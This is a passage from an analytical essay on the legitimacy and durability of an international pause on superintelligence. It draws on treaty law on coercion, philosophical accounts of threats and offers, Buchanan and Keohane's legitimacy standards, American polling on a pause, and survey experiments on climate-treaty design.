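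MIRI concedes that someone could object that the threat is unclear, not external, or impossible to defeat. It expects the danger to become clearer with time. In several of its examples, though, the danger became clear only through an attack. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the United States entered the war after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to talks between the United States and China but not to an alliance against AI, and a warning severe enough to produce one might come too late to act on.

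The lack of an external enemy matters more for compliance. Unlike Britain in the war against Germany, a member of an AI coalition might think it could win by secretly building superintelligence, which the coalition exists to prevent. Even with a real enemy, allies sometimes put their own interests first. Venice fought the Ottoman Empire alongside Spain at Lepanto in 1571 but made a separate peace two years later. In 1941 Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a nominally allied Communist army.

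Coalitions also tend to be short-lived. By MIRI's dates, the longest of its seven examples lasted ten years and most lasted five or fewer, while a halt to superintelligence might need to last for decades. MIRI says a coalition lasts only as long as its threat. An invading army remains visible until someone defeats it, but the better a pause worked, the fewer alarming AI systems people would see, and the harder it would be to persuade a new government that the danger remained. The NPT has lasted since 1970 partly because IAEA inspections and supplier controls continue when leaders are focused on other issues. MIRI would use many of the same methods for a halt.

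## Consent, fairness and the legitimacy of a pause

Most members of the NPT have kept their promises for decades while complaining that its terms are unfair. States might likewise obey a pause without believing that anyone had the right to impose it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate if it has a right to rule. Its officials are then morally justified in making rules and penalising those who break them. Everyone else has a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they think a rule is mistaken. People can be wrong about whether an institution has this right.

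A pause could be lawful and widely accepted but still be of doubtful legitimacy. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and it could probably order every state to stop large training runs. The order would bind governments that had never agreed to it. But the United States and China can veto any resolution, so the Council could not act against either of them for breaking the order, and other governments might doubt its right to issue one. Many would obey anyway to avoid sanctions.

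### Treaties signed under pressure

In the early hours of 15 March 1939, German ministers bullied the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, into signing away his country's independence. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and Hácha fainted before he signed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, has rules against both kinds of pressure. Article 51 denies any legal effect to consent obtained by acts or threats against a state's representative. Article 52 makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter.

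Neither article mentions sanctions. At the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties in Vienna, 19 developing countries proposed counting economic and political pressure as force. Western governments objected that such a vague rule would let states escape treaties they had come to dislike. The conference left Article 52 unchanged and condemned economic pressure in a separate, non-binding statement, the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*. *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state* (Del Negro, 2017) still counts non-military coercion among the biggest unresolved problems in treaty law.

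A state that joined a pause to escape trade sanctions would probably be bound by it, but one that joined because the coalition had threatened to bomb its data centres could argue that its consent was void. MIRI's draft allows attacks on states outside the agreement, so some later signatures might be open to this challenge unless the threats counted as lawful self-defence.

A state claiming it was forced into a treaty would need good evidence. Iceland told the International Court of Justice that it had accepted a fisheries agreement while the British navy was using force to oppose its fishing limits. The Court agreed in 1973 that force makes a treaty void, but would not accept so serious an accusation without proof.

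Both articles deal with how a state came to join. Penalties for cheating are easier to defend if the state accepted them when it signed.

### When refusing to sell chips is a threat

Robert Nozick proposed a test for telling threats from offers in his 1969 essay "Coercion". A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves a person worse off than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if accepting it leaves them better off.

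But "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. In Nozick's example, an owner beats a slave every day and proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which here is the moral one, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

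In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be (the moral baseline) and they have no reasonable alternative to giving in. Desperation alone does not make a proposal coercive. A patient who will die without an operation, for example, can still validly consent to it.

Suppose a coalition refuses to sell AI chips to a state until it joins a pause. This is a threat if the state was entitled to buy the chips, but otherwise the coalition is only withholding a favour.

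A state targeted by export controls can challenge them under world trade rules, which generally forbid members to ban exports. China did this in December 2022 against the American chip controls. But the rules make an exception for a country's essential security, and the United States maintains that no trade panel may review its use of that exception.

The moral case for withholding chips from a state depends on what the chips are for. A seller can usually choose its customers, and nobody is entitled to buy something in order to endanger other people with it. If frontier training is as dangerous as the coalition believes, a state has little claim to chips for that purpose. It has a better claim to chips for running existing models in its hospitals, especially if it has already paid for the chips.

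A coalition could make its refusal to sell AI chips less coercive by selling monitored chips for permitted uses to any state that let inspectors check them, whether or not the state joined. It would then refuse only the uses it thinks dangerous, but it would lose leverage, because fewer states would need to join to get chips. How coercive a refusal is also depends on whose chips they are. American companies can decline to sell their own products, but a coalition that stops Taiwan from selling to a willing customer puts pressure on both Taiwan and the customer.

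The choice of baseline also affects how Beijing might see an American offer to relax chip export controls in return for a halt. The offer is an inducement when measured against current policy, but if China was entitled to the chips all along, it has the same structure as the slave owner's proposal.

### Standards for a pause led by the United States and China

Even a genuine offer may leave a weak state with little choice. Buchanan and Keohane say that joining the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary" for such a state, because it would suffer so much by staying out. They conclude that a government's signature alone can't make an institution legitimate. Many governments also abuse their own citizens, and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. They propose a set of standards for legitimacy instead.

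| Standard | What it requires | How a US-China pause might do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democracies that respect rights keep agreeing to the institution | Badly, if the two powers set the terms before other democracies join |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in violating basic human rights | Depends on how members enforce it |
| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do much more good | Well, if the danger is real and the pause reduces it |
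| Integrity | Its conduct matches its stated rules and goals | Badly, if the leaders exempt their own laboratories |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can get information and contest its aims | Badly, if it treats most of its work as a military secret |

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the middle three standards it meets, and the more fully it meets them. On moral acceptability, Buchanan and Keohane consider the rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence the least controversial. Attacks that killed data-centre staff would raise an obvious problem under this standard.

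Privacy is not on that minimal list, but a long pause might affect it more than any other right. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read nearly everything people do with AI under Plan A, because inspectors would tap the data centres that run the models. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody records users' queries. Plan A would allow up to 100 billion without that guarantee, a million times as much. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives.

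Secrecy is harder to avoid, because inspectors who published everything they saw would give away the methods a cheat needs. Buchanan and Keohane want a very strong presumption of transparency that an institution can rebut with good reasons. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a buyer bring a mechanic, because outsiders can reasonably assume the worst of both. The staff of a pause agreement could publish the number of inspections, the number of registered chips and the reasons for each penalty, while keeping model designs secret.

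### Who decides when the pause ends

Dean Ball's first question to advocates of a pause, reproduced on Marginal Revolution, was what conditions would have to be met before it ended and who would decide. He also asked what would happen if one country thought the conditions had been met and the other did not.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty signed by every UN member and an international agency that approves large training runs. Developers could train general models more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee their safety, and PauseAI accepts that such a guarantee may never come. Plan A would leave the decision to political bargaining among its members, who would ban training practices that a majority of nations considered unsafe, with each nation's vote "weighted by bargaining clout". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that a fixed procedure would be easier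 to agree on, because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

The rule for ending a pause matters most when the two governments disagree. If both have to approve ending it, the more worried government can prolong it indefinitely, but so can a government that wants to keep its lead. If either can end it, the pause lasts only as long as the less worried government wants. A fixed expiry date with an option to renew lets both leave lawfully, but it also lets developers plan to have their next training run ready by that date.

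In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), American adults most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to determine how advanced AI develops, with AI companies in fourth place. A scientific panel could settle part of the dispute by judging whether a model had passed agreed tests. But if it put the remaining risk of catastrophe at 1%, somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, and scientists have no special right to make that choice for everyone else.

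Ending the pause in steps could limit the damage from a disagreement. If the panel was satisfied and one government was not, the members could raise the compute ceiling slightly, study what developers built, and lower it again if the results were alarming. This would not help if even a small increase was dangerous.

### Excluded states and two tiers

States outside the council would want to contest decisions such as where the ceiling is, who gets permitted chips, and whether a state has cheated. Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing from domestic administrative law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites objections and has to answer them. That would work for setting a ceiling but would be too slow for a suspected breakout. So a state that the coalition sabotaged by mistake would need a hearing afterwards, before people the coalition did not appoint, and compensation if it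 won. Under MIRI's draft, however, the coalition's own council reviews such attacks.

It would not be enough for the United States and China to be accountable only to each other. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

The two powers have a claim to more say over enforcement, because a pause cannot work without them and a small council can act quickly. That does not entitle them to do what they forbid to others. By that standard, the MIRI ceiling, which is the same for every country, is fairer than Plan A, which locks in an American lead in compute. Smaller companies similarly complain that a freeze among developers would lock in the lead of larger ones.

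A two-tier order is easier to defend if the upper tier's privileges are necessary for the pause and end with it. The ozone treaty, which gave developing countries extra time to comply, is a better model than the nuclear powers' open-ended promise to disarm. A pause could similarly give states with little compute a larger share of any permitted growth.

### Acting without consent to prevent a catastrophe

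Supporters of tough enforcement can reply that a state building superintelligence puts everyone at risk without asking them. If the coalition had to wait for that state's agreement, a single government could block measures meant to protect everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane argue similarly that an institution that restrains unjust wars does not lose its legitimacy just because a democracy waging one objects. They also accept that an institution with serious faults can be legitimate if the alternative is grim enough, no better institution is feasible, and the institution is able and willing to correct itself.

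Everyone knows that wars kill people, but governments disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. This disagreement may matter less than it seems. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A sceptic's estimate of 0.1% still amounts to 8 million, so even the sceptic might accept a good deal of pressure to prevent them.

The same arithmetic could also justify a war that killed several million people to remove a risk that nobody can measure. A government that wanted the war for other reasons could choose an estimate of the risk high enough to justify it. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. A pause would also harm people if it delayed medical discoveries.

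Because the risk is disputed, it seems reasonable to ask for more evidence for actions that are harder to undo. A coalition can resume chip sales within weeks if it was wrong to stop them, but it cannot reverse an air strike. Before ordering a strike, it should have evidence that would convince governments with no stake in the outcome.

### What Americans say about a pause

Support for a temporary pause is high in American polls. In July and August 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a proposal, attributed to "some experts", to temporarily pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure. The question did not mention costs or China.

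The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a similar figure, with 64% of respondents saying that developers should either wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable or never build it. This figure combines "not yet" with "never", so the majority may be less united than it looks. The institute also campaigns for such limits.

Other questions suggest that most people prefer caution to a complete halt. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which paired each policy with the strongest objection to it, found that voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

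Later that month, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The 64% figure does not measure support for a pause, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with slower development.

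The same poll complicates President Trump's argument that slowing down would help China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. However, pollsters did not ask respondents to choose between the two, and none of these polls covers Chinese opinion.

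### How the terms of a treaty change support

Research on climate treaties gives a better idea of how support changes when people see the costs. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports a survey of 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in the summer of 2012. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The survey randomly varied the agreements' cost, who paid, how many countries took part, how much of the world's emissions were covered, who monitored compliance and the penalty for missing a target. Differences in support therefore show the effect of each term. An earlier working paper, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), gives more detail.

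| Change in the agreement | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of national output | −10 |
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 2% | about −25 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 |
| Medium penalty instead of none | −2 |
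| High penalty instead of none | −5 |

These figures come from the working paper. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013), a summary of the published article, instead puts the effect of going from 20 countries to 80 at about 15 points, so its size is uncertain.

Cost had the largest effect on support. One per cent of output came to $107 a month for an average American household. But Jordan reports that changes in an agreement's design raised American support from 29% to 47%, and turned majorities against an agreement into majorities in favour in the other three countries. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, a later study, also found that people are readier to support costly climate policies when other countries act too.

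To test why participation matters, Bechtel and Scheve had people play a game in which they could give part of a prize to another player. Those who gave more when the other player gave more were almost twice as sensitive to how many countries had joined. People who already favoured climate cooperation also cared more about participation, probably because a larger agreement would achieve more.

Penalties large enough to enforce a pause may reduce public support for it. A low penalty raised support overall, though not clearly in Britain or the United States, and higher ones reduced it. The high penalty was only about $43 a month for an American household, and deterring an AI breakout could take far more. But respondents were considering what their own country might have to pay, and they might be less reluctant to punish others.

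People preferred an independent commission to having governments monitor themselves. Monitoring by Greenpeace or the United Nations put off people who were lukewarm about climate cooperation, and inspectors from AI safety groups might also put off people who doubt that AI is dangerous.

The experiment is old and covered only four rich democracies. A pause would also burden people less visibly than a monthly bill, mostly by depriving them of products and growth they would never see. They might resent it less at first, but opposition could rise quickly if another country produced a medicine or weapon that their own had given up the chance to develop.

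### How resentment could shorten a pause

Buchanan and Keohane think support for an institution may last longer if it rests on more than self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats weaken. A state that signed only under threat, like the follower in the earlier payoff example, can delay inspectors, hide chips and pay for a domestic chip industry long before it leaves. The coalition would then have more reason to suspect that state and might add pressure, which would confirm the state's grievance.

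In June 1919 the Allies threatened to invade Germany unless it signed the Treaty of Versailles, and international law then allowed such threats. The treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft and tanks. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and the Allied inspectors left in 1927. Hitler, who had built support partly by attacking the treaty, openly rejected its military limits in 1935. Resentment was one of several reasons the limits broke down, but they did restrict German forces for about 15 years.

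People can come to accept terms that were imposed on them. American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's postwar constitution in 1946, and the country went more than 75 years without amending it, largely because many Japanese came to value it. A state that joined a pause reluctantly might also come to support it if its people benefited from permitted AI and its government had a real say over the terms. Regular review conferences would help by letting members renegotiate an unpopular rule without leaving. In a democracy, the conferences might also make a candidate who promised to withdraw less appealing, even one backed by the AI industry's election spending.
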